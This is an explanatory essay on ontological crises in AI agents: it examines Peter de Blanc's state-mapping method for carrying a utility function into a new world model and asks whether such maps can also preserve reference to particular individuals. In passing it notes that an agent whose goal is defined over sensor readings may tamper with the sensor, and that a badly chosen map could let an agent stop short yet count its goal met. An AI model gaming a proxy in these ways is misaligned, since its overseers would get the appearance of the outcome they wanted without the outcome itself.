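# Can formal mappings between world models carry individuals as well as values?

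## What is the difference between carrying over a value and carrying over a reference?

A world model is the set of states, objects and rules that an agent uses to predict what it will observe. Computer scientists also call it an ontology, which in philosophy means the study of what exists. In this literature, an agent is any person or thing that acts to reach a goal. Researchers usually write the goal as a utility function, which gives every state of the model a number, higher for the states the agent should prefer.

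A goal of this sort is defined within one model. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer apply to anything, because the states that had numbers are gone. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis and argued that the agent must resolve it before it can plan towards its goals. LessWrong, a community forum on reasoning and AI, gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that motives that came from that faith suddenly look obsolete or even senseless. A person in that position manages somehow, but a program needs a rule for carrying its goal over to the new model.

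### An agent that must hold a temperature

De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function is ultimately a function of their movement. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent may then predict the region's behavior better than before, but it no longer has a definition of its goal.

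One solution is to define the goal over sensor readings alone, since the possible readings are the same whatever the model. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders wanted a change in the world, and a reading is only a proxy for that change. An agent that pursues the reading may tamper with the sensor instead.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. Write O₀ for the old model, O₁ for the new one and U for the old utility function. A state map φ takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀, and the agent scores a new state s by averaging the old scores:

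(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t), summed over the old states t.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that φ sends some quantum state to "20 degrees" with probability 0.9 and to "21 degrees" with probability 0.1, and that U is 1 at 20 degrees and 0 elsewhere. The expected value of U for the quantum state is then 0.9. The agent gets this value by pulling U back, which means mapping the new state to the old model and applying the old function there. De Blanc chooses φ by searching for the map closest to an isomorphism, a perfect structural match, but the example only requires that such a φ exists.

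This goal doesn't depend on any particular atoms. If outside air replaces the air in the room and the room is warmed back to 20 degrees, the agent has met its goal with a new set of atoms. The other stock examples are similar. *Rescuing the utility function*, a page on Arbital, the reference site started by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes someone who values warmth and learns that warmth is vibrating particles. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* describes a machine that is supposed to make as much diamond as possible. When it learns nuclear physics, it should conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons.

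Even these goals are hard to translate. Once the diamond machine knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. According to LessWrong, nobody has even a candidate formula for the translation. That seems unfair to de Blanc, whose method is surely a candidate, although by his own account it is ad hoc, limited to a certain class of models, and intractable for large ones.

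### An agent that must protect Ann and Bea

A second invented agent has instructions to protect two people, Ann and Bea. Its old model contains a list of people, each with a place and a state of health, and its goal refers to two entries on that list. Its new model has no such list, and perhaps describes the world as fields or as an enormous web of interacting cells. Like the first agent, this one needs a number for each state in the new model, but it also seems to need to know which things in that model are Ann and Bea.

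An agent chooses by comparing utilities, so there is a case that carrying over the value is enough, with no separate step for the reference. If φ maps a new state to the old state "Ann safe, Bea in danger", the utility follows without anyone having to identify any part of the new state as Ann. But φ gives the correct utility only if it maps the right new states to "Ann safe", and it is hard to see what makes them the right ones except that Ann herself is safe in them. Whoever or whatever constructs φ therefore has to settle who is who, even if only implicitly.

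An individual is one particular object or person, such as Ann. A referent is the individual that a name or other pointer picks out. A kind is a sort of thing with many members, such as carbon atoms or people. A role is a position that different individuals can fill. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) borrows a version of the distinction between individuals and roles from Basic Formal Ontology, a general scheme for classifying what exists. In that scheme, a patient is a thing with relations and qualities of its own, while a role is an optional property that depends on something outside the thing, as when John is an employee at ACME Corporation. If John quits and ACME hires someone else in his place, the role is the same but a different person holds it.

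Kinds are easier than individuals to carry over when the model changes. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what the variables in an agent's model correspond to outside it, illustrates this with trees. Trees occur all over the Earth, and looking at one probably gives information about others, so even an alien with a radically different world model could recognise the pattern. A search for such recurring patterns might find people, but it would not determine which of them is Ann, because there is only one of her. The essay also gives an example of a goal about an individual, the wish that someone who went missing ten years ago lives out a happy life. A happy stranger would not fulfil that wish, even one with the missing person's face.

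"The same" has two meanings. Two mugs off one production line are qualitatively the same, meaning exactly alike, but they are still two mugs. Ann at five and Ann at fifty differ in almost every quality but are numerically the same, meaning they are one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) introduces the old puzzle of how this is possible with two statements that both look true and seem to conflict: if an object really changes, there can't literally be one and the same thing before and after the change, and if there isn't, then no one object has changed. A change of model raises a different problem, because Ann doesn't change when the agent learns quantum mechanics. The agent must match its old description of Ann to a new one, and it has made a mistake if the new one describes her double.

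Instructions can be ambiguous in a related way. "Protect the person in flat 12" may mean whoever lives there, so if Ann moves out and Carl moves in, the agent should protect Carl. Or the speaker may have mentioned the flat only to identify Ann, in which case the agent should keep protecting her at her new address. Both readings refer to Ann on the day of the order, so knowing who lives where that day can't show which one the speaker meant.

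A new model can separate a description from the person the speaker has in mind, even when nothing in the world has changed. Pärnpuu (2016), in the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, mentions the goal of locating "my sister" when the speaker has no sister. That goal has no referent, so the best an agent can do is report that. Suppose instead that the speaker grew up with a particular girl and has her in mind, but she turns out to be no relation. The description now fits nobody, but the person the speaker means is alive and an agent could find her.

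### Goals that depend on who is who

This difference matters for some goals but not others. With two people, each either safe or in danger, the old model has four states. Their scores under three simple goals are as follows.

| Old state | Number of safe people | Protect Ann | Protect both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bea safe | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Ann safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Bea safe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
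| Neither safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping Ann and Bea throughout switches the two middle rows. The first and last columns of scores stay the same, but the "protect Ann" column changes.

Let π be any reshuffling of the individuals, and let πt be the old state t with people's situations exchanged accordingly. A goal is indifferent to who is who if U(πt) = U(t) for every state t and every π. Suppose an agent's state map is wrong only in that it mixes people up, so that it amounts to the correct φ followed by some reshuffling π. The agent then scores a new state s at Σ φ(t | s) · U(πt). If the goal is indifferent, this equals the correct score, Σ φ(t | s) · U(t), so the mix-up has no effect. If the goal depends on who is who, U(πt) differs from U(t) for at least one reshuffling and one state, and an agent whose map contains that mistake can act on a wrong score.

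The difference matters when, for example, an agent can rescue only one of two women, Ann or a stranger, from a burning building. Its new model shows two possible outcomes, one for each rescue. If the agent's goal is to maximise the number of safe people, it scores both outcomes at 1, so confusing them does no harm by that measure. If its goal is to protect Ann, it scores one outcome at 1 and the other at 0. A mapping that swaps the two women would then lead it to leave Ann in the building and score that outcome at 1.

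"Protect both" lies in between. It treats Ann and Bea alike, so a map that confuses the two does no harm. But if the model also includes Carl, a map that confuses Bea with Carl makes the agent guard the wrong pair. The original instruction to protect Ann and Bea is of this type. The agent must find the two of them among everyone else, but it has to tell them apart only if they need different things, for example if Bea is allergic to a drug that Ann takes.

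Indifferent goals are still not easy to carry over. An agent that counts safe people must recognise people in the new model and tell one from two. *Ontology identification* uses chimpanzees to illustrate the difficulty of recognising people. If "person" is rewritten in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities, the new wording implicitly decides whether a chimpanzee is one. A blog post, *Ontological Crises* (2018), describes another difficulty, this time from physics. Its imaginary AI holds that only people who exist at present matter morally, and its programmer assumed a Newtonian universe with a single present, which relativity does not have. If each copy of the AI uses its own frame of reference, two copies moving at very different speeds may disagree by centuries about when people in a distant galaxy begin to count, even though they agree on all the facts. This crisis concerns who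 belongs to a class, and the AI could resolve it without learning which of those distant people is which.

In the discussion thread *Which values are stable under ontology*, one commenter remarks that people did not stop valuing people on learning that they are collections of atoms and have no immortal souls. Another replies that the medieval and modern concepts of a human differ in ways that mattered a great deal to medieval believers. Both comments are about human beings as a kind, not about particular people. Parents who accepted atomic theory could still tell which collection of atoms was their daughter, most likely because they never gave up the old model. They went on recognising her by her face and voice, and used physics for other purposes. An agent that really replaces its model could not fall back on the old one, so the human record may be less encouraging than it looks.

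### The exact question

Is there a principled rule that matches each individual in an old world model to the right individual in a new one, given a map between the two models' states?

Such a rule would be an object correspondence. It would map each individual in the old model to an individual in the new one, or to several if the new model splits what the old one treated as a unit. "Principled" means that the rule works from the structure of the models and the map, without anyone labeling individuals in the new model by hand. "Right" means that the rule picks out Ann herself, not a perfect lookalike. If an old name never had a referent, the rule should not supply one.

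Philosophers have debated a closely related problem. *Essence and Identity* (Koslicki, 2020) recounts W. V. Quine's challenge to those who ascribe essential properties to things: to give necessary and sufficient conditions for an individual's identity across possible worlds, the ways things might have been. He also objected that a series of small changes from one world to the next can turn anything into anything. An agent that revises its model slightly a hundred times could drift in much the same way. But the agent has one advantage. Possible worlds are alternatives to one another, and some philosophers doubt that Ann herself exists in any but her own, so they settle for a counterpart, the thing in another world that best plays her part. Two world models are rival descriptions of a single reality, so if Ann is in it, there is a fact about which part of the better description concerns her.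 However, the agent has only the descriptions and its sensor readings to identify that part.

Little published work seems to address the question directly. De Blanc mentions goals that refer to "entities within" an ontology, but he then assumes that utility functions range over states, and φ and U∘φ act on states alone. Pärnpuu described the literature as small and superficial in 2016, though it has grown since. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) contains the nearest recent theorems, which give conditions under which one agent can guarantee that the hidden variables in its model are a function of those in another agent's. The result is stated for variables in general and does not establish whether some variable could stand for Ann in particular. The best match in form is LessWrong's informal entry *The pointers problem*, which asks for a function from the chair in an agent's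 model to the chair in the world but does not supply one.

Short searches of the web and recent preprints found no paper that extends de Blanc's map to particular people or things. This is weak evidence that none exists, and relevant work may use different terms. The Ann and Bea cases and their calculations are therefore new. They rely on de Blanc's definitions and elementary algebra, and no one else has checked them.

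## How does de Blanc's mapping between two models work?

De Blanc's method applies to finite state models, in which the world is in one of a limited number of states. When the agent takes an action, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the sensors give a reading that depends on the state. These models can be written as a few tables of numbers, so two models can be compared using arithmetic.

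### Models written as matrices

Each action x has a transition matrix T(x). Column i of this matrix lists the probabilities of the next state if the agent takes action x in state i, so every column adds up to 1. Column i of the output matrix A lists the probabilities of the possible sensor readings in state i. If the agent is unsure which state it is in, it can represent its beliefs as a column of probabilities p. After action x its beliefs are T(x)p, and A·T(x)p gives the probability it should assign to each sensor reading.

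A new model has new matrices, usually of a different size. De Blanc assumes that the sensors and motors stay fixed, so both models have the same possible readings and the same actions. "Step left" is the same command to the same motor before and after the change. At the start, only these shared readings and actions connect the two models.

The state map φ is a matrix too, with a column for each new state and a row for each old one. With U as a row of numbers, one for each old state, the new utility function is the product Uφ. This is the averaging rule from the temperature example, U∘φ, in matrix form.

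### The three requirements

De Blanc sets three requirements for the mapping φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to an isomorphism.

The first requirement matters most for Ann and Bea. "Structure" here means the numbers in T and A. If a state in the old model is labeled "Ann safe" and an engineer has given a state in the new model the same label, the search for φ must ignore the match. This makes sense because a label inside a program is an arbitrary string. The programmer could have written "state 17" instead, and a model that the agent learned for itself may have no readable labels. But the method also discards anything outside the transitions and readings that ties a state to Ann.

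### Exact ways for two models to match

A lamp with one button shows what "isomorphic" means and how it differs from two looser kinds of match. Each press switches the lamp on or off, and a sensor reports light or dark. The old model of the lamp has two states, "on" and "off".

An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing of states that preserves all transitions and readings. If the new model has states called 1 and 0 that follow the same rules, pairing "on" with 1 and "off" with 0 is an isomorphism, because the two models differ only in the names of their states.

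A homomorphism also preserves the behavior but can send many states to one. Suppose the new model includes a coin under the table that no action moves and no sensor detects. The new model then has four states, because the lamp can be on or off and the coin can be heads or tails. A map that leaves out the coin sends these four states to the old model's two. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the exact condition for decision processes, which are models with actions and rewards. The detailed states that map to the same abstract state form a group. States in the same group must have the same reward and the same chance of moving into any given group.

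The same definition lets a homomorphism rename actions, and the renaming can differ between states. If someone rewired a robot to swap "left" and "right", a homomorphism could match the old "left" with the new "right". De Blanc's mapping doesn't allow this because its motors are fixed. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* notes that the homomorphism construction reduces to ordinary bisimulation if the actions have to keep their labels.

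Bisimulation is a relation between states and need not be a function. Two related states must give the same reading, and for every action the agent can take, they must lead with equal probability to states that are also related. The idea comes from the study of computer processes that run concurrently. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits it to Milner (1980) and Park (1981), and the probabilistic version to Larsen and Skou (1991) among others. Within a single model, pairing each state only with itself is always a bisimulation, so researchers usually want the largest one, which groups as many states as possible.

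A bisimulation is looser than a homomorphism and can relate models that no homomorphism connects. For example, the lamp with the coin has four states, and so does a lamp with a hidden card, red or blue, that every press reshuffles at random. Neither model maps homomorphically onto the other, because only one has random transitions. But if we relate any two states that agree on whether the lamp is on, each model can match the other's visible behavior press by press, which makes the relation a bisimulation.

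An observer can't tell bisimilar models apart by pressing buttons and watching sensors. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) proves a converse for one class of models with observations, that two models are bisimilar if they can produce exactly the same sequences of actions and observations from their starting states. The paper also shows how a sequence can rule out a model. For example, a model with a single state can't produce the same reading twice and then its opposite, because that state would have to show both.

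*Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) reports that earlier researchers found bisimulation too stringent, since everything must match exactly, and replaced it with a bisimulation metric, which gives a distance between any two states. For each action, the metric combines the difference between the two states' immediate rewards with the distance between their likely next states. The largest result across all actions is the distance between the two states. Bisimilar states are at distance zero, and states that behave almost alike are close together. De Blanc also wants a graded measure, but his applies to a whole pair of maps rather than to pairs of states.

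### The quantity that the agent minimises

Besides φ, de Blanc introduces a back map φ⁻¹, which takes each old state to a probability distribution over new ones. Despite the notation, φ usually has no inverse. The agent chooses both maps together.

The two maps give the agent a second way to predict. Starting from a state in the new model, it can translate to the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined matrix, φ⁻¹T₀(x)φ, should be close to the new model's transition matrix, T₁(x). In the other direction, φT₁(x)φ⁻¹ should be close to T₀(x). Both models share the same sensor readings, so predicted readings don't need to be translated back. A₀φ should therefore be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

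De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. For a distribution P and an approximation Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) · log₂(P(k)/Q(k)), summed over the outcomes k.

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is measured in bits. It is zero if P and Q are identical and infinite if Q assigns zero probability to something that has a positive probability under P. It also depends on the order of P and Q. If P is a fair coin and Q gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence of P from Q is about 0.74 bits, but the divergence of Q from P is about 0.53 bits.

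The agent adds up the divergences over all actions and all columns. Let i run over the new states and j over the old ones, and let a subscript pick out a column. The total is then the sum of four parts:

- Σₓ Σᵢ D( T₁(x)ᵢ ‖ [φ⁻¹T₀(x)φ]ᵢ )
- Σₓ Σⱼ D( T₀(x)ⱼ ‖ [φT₁(x)φ⁻¹]ⱼ )
- Σᵢ D( A₁ᵢ ‖ [A₀φ]ᵢ )
- Σⱼ D( A₀ⱼ ‖ [A₁φ⁻¹]ⱼ )

The last two parts correct a slip in the paper, whose printed sensor terms combine matrices with mismatched dimensions. They instead use the comparisons described in the paper's text, for which the dimensions match.

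This total differs from all three exact notions, as the lamp with the coin shows. Forgetting the coin is a homomorphism. But suppose the back map assigns heads and tails equal probability. Starting from "on, heads", translating through the old model then gives "off, heads" a probability of only one half, whereas the new model predicts it with certainty. This adds one bit for each of the four states, or four bits in all. If we replace the coin with the reshuffled card, the same kind of translation adds nothing, because the new model's own prediction about the card is also fifty-fifty. So losing hidden details increases the total only if those details persist.

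The card example also shows a small gap between the criterion and the second requirement. Suppose the old and new models both contain the lamp and the reshuffled card, so they are isomorphic. The isomorphism scores zero, the minimum, but so does a map that keeps the lamp and replaces the card with a fair guess, which is not an isomorphism. If the old goal gave 1 to states with a red card and 0 to the others, the guessing map would give every new state a value of 0.5. The agent can't choose between the two maps by minimizing the criterion alone.

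De Blanc's paper gives little reason for choosing this divergence over other measures, and an early reader complained about that. He also gives every state equal weight, so a state the agent will almost never enter counts as much as one it enters every day. *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (2013), a paper on shrinking Markov chains (models with transitions but no actions), uses a divergence that weights each state by how often the chain visits it. De Blanc could hardly use that weighting unchanged, because how often an agent visits a state depends on how it acts, and an agent in an ontological crisis doesn't yet have a goal to act on.

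### A corridor that gains a square

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to reach the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. Suppose that the agent can step left or right, that stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is, and that its only sensor gives a signal only on the rightmost square. The matrices for the old four-square model are as follows, with squares numbered from the left.

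```
Step left      Step right     Sensor
1 1 0 0        0 0 0 0        1 1 1 0   (no signal)
0 0 1 0        1 0 0 0        0 0 0 1   (signal)
0 0 0 1        0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0        0 0 1 1
```

For example, the third column of "step left" has its 1 in the second row because a step left from square 3 leads to square 2. The new matrices follow the same pattern.

```
Step left      Step right     Sensor
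1 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      1 1 1 1 0   (no signal)
0 0 1 0 0      1 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 1   (signal)
0 0 0 1 0      0 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 1      0 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 1 1
```

The two corridors can't be matched exactly, because the new one has one more square than the old. If the agent starts at the right-hand end and takes four steps left and then three steps right, it ends up back at the signal in the old corridor but one square short of it in the new one. A similar test distinguishes every other pair of one old and one new square, so no new square is bisimilar to any old one. De Blanc therefore needs an approximate criterion.

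The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters in this example. Each model is certain where a step leads, so with the model's own prediction first, each transition term is −log₂ of the probability that the detour gives to the correct square. If we reversed the order, the total would be infinite for every φ, because the detour can't reproduce all the results of a left step in the new corridor with certainty. That step can end on any of four squares, but the detour goes through a left step in the old corridor, which can end on only three.

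De Blanc found the maps by hill-climbing. The program starts from random values for φ and φ⁻¹, tries small changes, and keeps those that lower the total. It stops when no small change helps, which may be at a local optimum, where the maps are better than any similar pair but worse than some quite different pair. De Blanc ran the search ten times, found several local optima, and took the best. In his best φ, the right-hand end of the new corridor maps to the right-hand end of the old one, so that end keeps its utility of 1.

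A separate hand calculation with the matrices above gives one local optimum that merges the two left-hand squares and another that blends the middle. Nobody else has checked this calculation.

| New square | Merging map sends it to | Blending map sends it to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old 1 | Old 1 |
| 2 | Old 1 | Old 2 |
| 3 | Old 2 | Old 2 or 3, half each |
| 4 | Old 3 | Old 3 |
| 5 | Old 4 | Old 4 |
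| Total divergence | 7.2 bits | 9.8 bits |

The back map that goes with the merging map sends old square 1 to new squares 1 and 2 with equal probability. It sends old square 2 to new square 2 with probability 0.25 and to new square 3 with probability 0.75, and it sends old squares 3 and 4 to new squares 4 and 5. One term in the total comes from a left step from new square 3, which should end on new square 2. The route through the old model translates new square 3 to old square 2, steps left to old square 1, and translates back to new square 1 or 2 with equal probability. The result is right half the time, which adds one bit to the total. Eight of the eighteen transition terms have some loss of this kind, while all the sensor terms are zero. The same kind of loss appears as a round-trip error when a new model splits one thing into two.

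The merging map does better because it matches squares by their distance from the signal. New squares 2 to 5 are three, two, one and zero steps from the right-hand end, and so are the old squares they map to. All the distortion is at the far left. The blending map gets both ends right but distorts the middle, where steps in either direction often lead the detour to the wrong square.

If the old goal gives 1 to the right-hand square and 0 to the rest, then U∘φ is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 under both maps. The sensor terms largely determine this result. If φ sent new square 5 to the old right-hand end with probability only one half, the old model would predict the signal only half the time, which adds a penalty of one bit. If the probability were zero, the penalty would be infinite. Likewise, φ can't send new square 4 to the old right-hand end with certainty, because there is no signal on new square 4.

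Without the sensor, the mirror image of the merging map, which merges the two squares on the right instead, would score the same 7.2 bits. If the agent used that map, new squares 4 and 5 would both have a utility of 1, and the agent could stop one square short of the end and count its goal as achieved. The structure of the moves alone doesn't determine which end gets the extra square, but in this small case a single fixed sensor does.

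### A smooth goal becomes a staircase

In 2013 Thomas Colthurst, who liked the paper's premise, argued that U∘φ is probably not the utility function the agent really wants. In his example, the old model has positions 0 to 9, the new one has positions 0 to 99, and the old goal is to get as far along the line as possible, so U(x) = x. The natural map divides a new position by ten and rounds down. U∘φ therefore rises only at every tenth position, so the agent gains nothing by moving from 41 to 49 but gains a whole point by moving from 49 to 50.

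Colthurst would prefer a smooth function such as x/10. In general, he would start with a prior over utility functions, a judgement of how plausible each one is before looking at the case. The agent then picks the most plausible function whose average over each group of new states equals the old value for that group. Over the whole numbers from 40 to 49, x/10 averages 4.45 rather than 4, but subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without changing the agent's preferences. Colthurst suggests a prior that favours smooth, simple and symmetric functions. Favouring symmetry would suit an agent that counts safe people better than one that has to protect Ann. He also thought that the evidence for a new model usually supplies the map as well, which would make searching for one unnecessary.

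One reader replied that de Blanc's φ is probabilistic, so if its probabilities shift gradually, the new utility changes gradually too. In Colthurst's example, φ could send position 43 to old position 4 with probability 0.7 and to old position 5 with probability 0.3. Position 43 would have a utility of 4.3, as Colthurst wanted. This method runs out of old positions to mix only at the far end, beyond 90.

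A smooth translation is possible, as the reply says, but the agent has to use the φ with the smallest total divergence, and the corridor example suggests that this φ can produce flat steps. Suppose the old goal rises evenly and gives the four squares 0, 1, 2 and 3. The blending map turns this into 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, which rises at every step. The merging map turns it into 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, which has a flat step on the left, and it has the smaller total divergence by about 2.6 bits. The damage in this case is small, because an agent that looks two steps ahead would still walk to the right. An agent that has to trade progress along the corridor against something else could make a worse choice, such as refusing to give up anything to get from square 1 to square 2.

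So Colthurst's objection still holds in a weaker form. De Blanc's criterion ranks maps only by how well they predict, without reference to the utility function U, and two maps that predict almost equally well can give quite different values to the same state. An agent using this criterion has no reason to prefer the map that better preserves its goal.

### The limits de Blanc states

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and offers no proof that the map with the smallest total is the right translation. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, later described a counterexample to relying on bisimulation for this purpose. One early reader was unsure whether he meant the algorithm seriously or only as a teaching device.

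The method also covers only finite models. Positions and velocities in classical physics vary continuously, so the method doesn't apply even to the temperature example that motivates the paper unless someone first divides them into a finite number of states.

The search is intractable for large finite models. The corridor needs only 31 free numbers, 15 for φ and 16 for φ⁻¹, but the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no fact a model tracks. A model with thirty such facts, very few for a world with people in it, has more than a billion states, and a map between two models of that size has more than a billion billion entries. An agent could greatly reduce the number of entries by translating people and objects one at a time instead of whole states, but de Blanc's φ does not divide a state into parts.

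## Does a map between states tell you which object is which?

De Blanc's φ relates whole states to whole states. Ann is one entry in the old model's list of people, and a state covers everyone on that list, so φ doesn't directly specify which new object is Ann. De Blanc leaves mappings between "larger, structured ontologies" as an open problem. An agent might still be able to infer from φ which object is Ann, or might not need to know.

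### Predicates and names travel differently

A predicate is a statement that is true or false in each state, such as "Ann is safe". We can write it as a function P that is 1 in the states where the statement is true and 0 elsewhere. Because φ maps new states to old ones, the agent can pull P back from the old model to the new one, just as it does with a utility function. If φ is probabilistic, the result is the probability that Ann is safe.

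Any function carries predicates backwards like this. *Distributed Conceptual Structures* (2018) gives the general rule for systems in which instances fall under types. One function, f, takes each instance in the second system to an instance in the first, and another, g, takes each type in the first to a type in the second. The two functions are compatible if f(b) has type α exactly when b has type g(α). *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-theoretic Semantics* (2026) uses the same definition, under the name infomorphism, to describe how information flows between the parts of a system. If states are the instances and predicates are the types, φ and the operation of pulling predicates back along it are such a pair.

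Carrying a name forward requires a function from old individuals to new ones. The back map φ⁻¹ runs in that direction, but like φ, it maps only whole states. A function from new individuals to old ones would not be enough, because it might send one, five or no new individuals to the old individual named "Ann".

φ also contains no information beyond the translated predicates. Take the predicate "the old state is exactly t". Pulled back to a new state s, it has the value φ(t | s), so anyone who has the translations of all such predicates can write out φ row by row. *On the equivalence of state transformer semantics and predicate transformer semantics* (2014) proves a much more general one-to-one correspondence of this kind. φ can therefore settle which new object is Ann only if the truths about her settle it.

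### The case for stopping at truths

Perhaps the agent needs to know only what is true of Ann, not which part of the new model is Ann. "Ann is safe", "Ann is in the kitchen" and "Ann is with Bea" are all predicates on old states. φ therefore gives each of them, like any other statement about Ann that the old model can express, a truth value or a probability in every new state. If φ is accurate, the agent can predict how any action would change these values. The agent at the burning building can then score both rescues correctly, and identifying a part of the new model as Ann would change neither score.

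Philosophers have two standards for reducing the objects of one theory to those of another, and they differ on whether the reduction must match objects with objects. According to *Quine's Criterion of Ontological Reduction*, the usual standard is that the new theory can define the old theory's predicates. Quine required a proxy function, which assigns each object of the old theory an object of the new one. An accurate φ comes close to meeting the usual standard, while an object correspondence is much like a proxy function.

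### Two bits

A very small example shows how the two standards differ. The example and its calculations are invented, but the calculations are short enough to check by hand.

The old model has two objects, x and y, each either 0 or 1. Let x = 1 mean that Ann is safe and y = 1 mean that Bea is safe. One button flips x, another flips y, and the sensors show both. The new model has objects u and v, where u = x and v = x XOR y, which is 1 if x and y differ and 0 otherwise. The new model has the same buttons and sensor readings.

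| New state (u, v) | φ sends it to (x, y) | New state after "flip x" | New state after "flip y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

This φ is a perfect isomorphism, with a total divergence of zero. No other φ scores zero, because the sensors give a different reading in each of the four states. The agent can therefore tell which new state matches which old one.

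Ann corresponds to the object u in the new model, but no object there corresponds to Bea. She is safe exactly when u and v differ, so changing either one alone changes whether she is safe. In the new model, Bea is a relation between u and v. Yet φ preserves all the truths about her. It gives "Bea is safe" the right truth value in every state, and the button that rescues her still works.

Asking which new object is the same individual as an old one is meaningful only if a model's division into objects is more than a convenient way to describe its state. If any function of the new state can count as an object, Bea could be "u XOR v", even though the new model does not list that object. But every old individual would then have a new object under every φ, and asking which one it is would be meaningless.

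In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) uses the same two bits to study such divisions. He calls a set of variables a factorization if every combination of their values picks out exactly one state. Four states can be divided into two bits in three ways: {x, y}, {x, v} and {y, v}. De Blanc's matrices don't record a choice among them, but statistics can give a reason to choose one. If x and v vary independently, Garrabrant's method treats them as more primitive and y as derived from them. An agent with data like that would have good reason to treat Bea as the derived quantity.

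In the example, an agent has no reason to switch models. The old model even fits the buttons better, because "flip x" changes one object in it and two in the new model. But some trained systems do divide things up this way. OthelloGPT is a neural network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Linear probes that sorted squares into black, white and empty never exceeded 75% accuracy. Those that sorted squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, reached 99.6%. "Mine" means that the disc's colour matches the player whose turn it is, so it has the same XOR form as v. A non-linear probe could still recover black and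 white with 98.7% accuracy. The parallel with Bea is only partial, because the network still represents each square separately and recodes only what is on it.

Physics has a closer parallel. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ and positions r₁ and r₂ can also be described by their centre of mass R and their separation ρ:

R = (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂)/(m₁ + m₂), ρ = r₁ − r₂.

These equations can be reversed, so no information is lost:

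r₁ = R + m₂ρ/(m₁ + m₂), r₂ = R − m₁ρ/(m₁ + m₂).

Neither R nor ρ corresponds to the first body, whose position depends on both. Jeknić-Dugić, Dugić and colleagues (2012), in *Quantum Structures of the Hydrogen Atom*, discuss the case where the bodies are an electron and a proton. The new description is useful because the centre of mass and the separation don't interact in an isolated atom, whereas the electron and proton attract each other. The authors remark that the centre of mass of two apples is an empty point, but argue that in the atom neither division is more real than the other. Different experiments favour different divisions. Light from an excited atom gives information about the separation, while knocking the electron out reveals the electron.

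How closely an old object matches a new one also depends on the masses. A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so it lies very close to the atom's centre of mass, and an agent that treated the proton and the centre of mass as the same object would make only a tiny error. The electron's position depends heavily on both R and ρ. If the two bodies have equal mass, neither closely matches a single new object.

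### Asking, counting and voting

Scoring outcomes requires only truths about them, so choosing the action with the best expected score does too. Other tasks seem to require the person herself, such as asking Ann for her consent, counting her among the people present, or giving her a vote.

The agent asks Ann a question by sending commands to its motors, not by pointing at part of its own model, and those commands are the same as before. If the old model has a state in which Ann has heard the question and agreed to it, φ gives the probability of that state after each action. The agent can act so that she hears the question and then check the predicate for her answer.

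Counting also works through φ. The number of safe people is x + y, which is 0, 1, 2 and 1 in the four new states, in the order of the table. If the agent instead counts the new model's own objects with u + v, it gets 0, 1, 1 and 2. It would then find one safe person when both women are safe, and two when only Bea is in danger.

A vote is harder because its result is a predicate on old states, but the result must also be one that could have changed if Bea had voted the other way. Causal models express this with interventions, which set one variable to a chosen value and leave the others alone. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives a rule for translating them. An intervention has a translation if the set of all states that agree with it maps to a set in the other model where some variables are fixed and the rest are free. "Set x to 1" becomes "set u to 1". "Set y to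 1" has no translation, because it gives the new states (0, 1) and (1, 0), where neither u nor v is fixed but they can't vary freely either.

One of Beckers and Halpern's examples is an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33. A coarser model keeps the groups' totals and the winner, which is enough to predict how advertising affects the result. But it isn't clear what "make voter 3 vote yes" would correspond to in that model. The two-bit agent can avoid this problem because its φ loses no information. It can take two old states that differ only in y, find the corresponding states in the new model, and compare them, but it must remember how the old model divided states into x and y.

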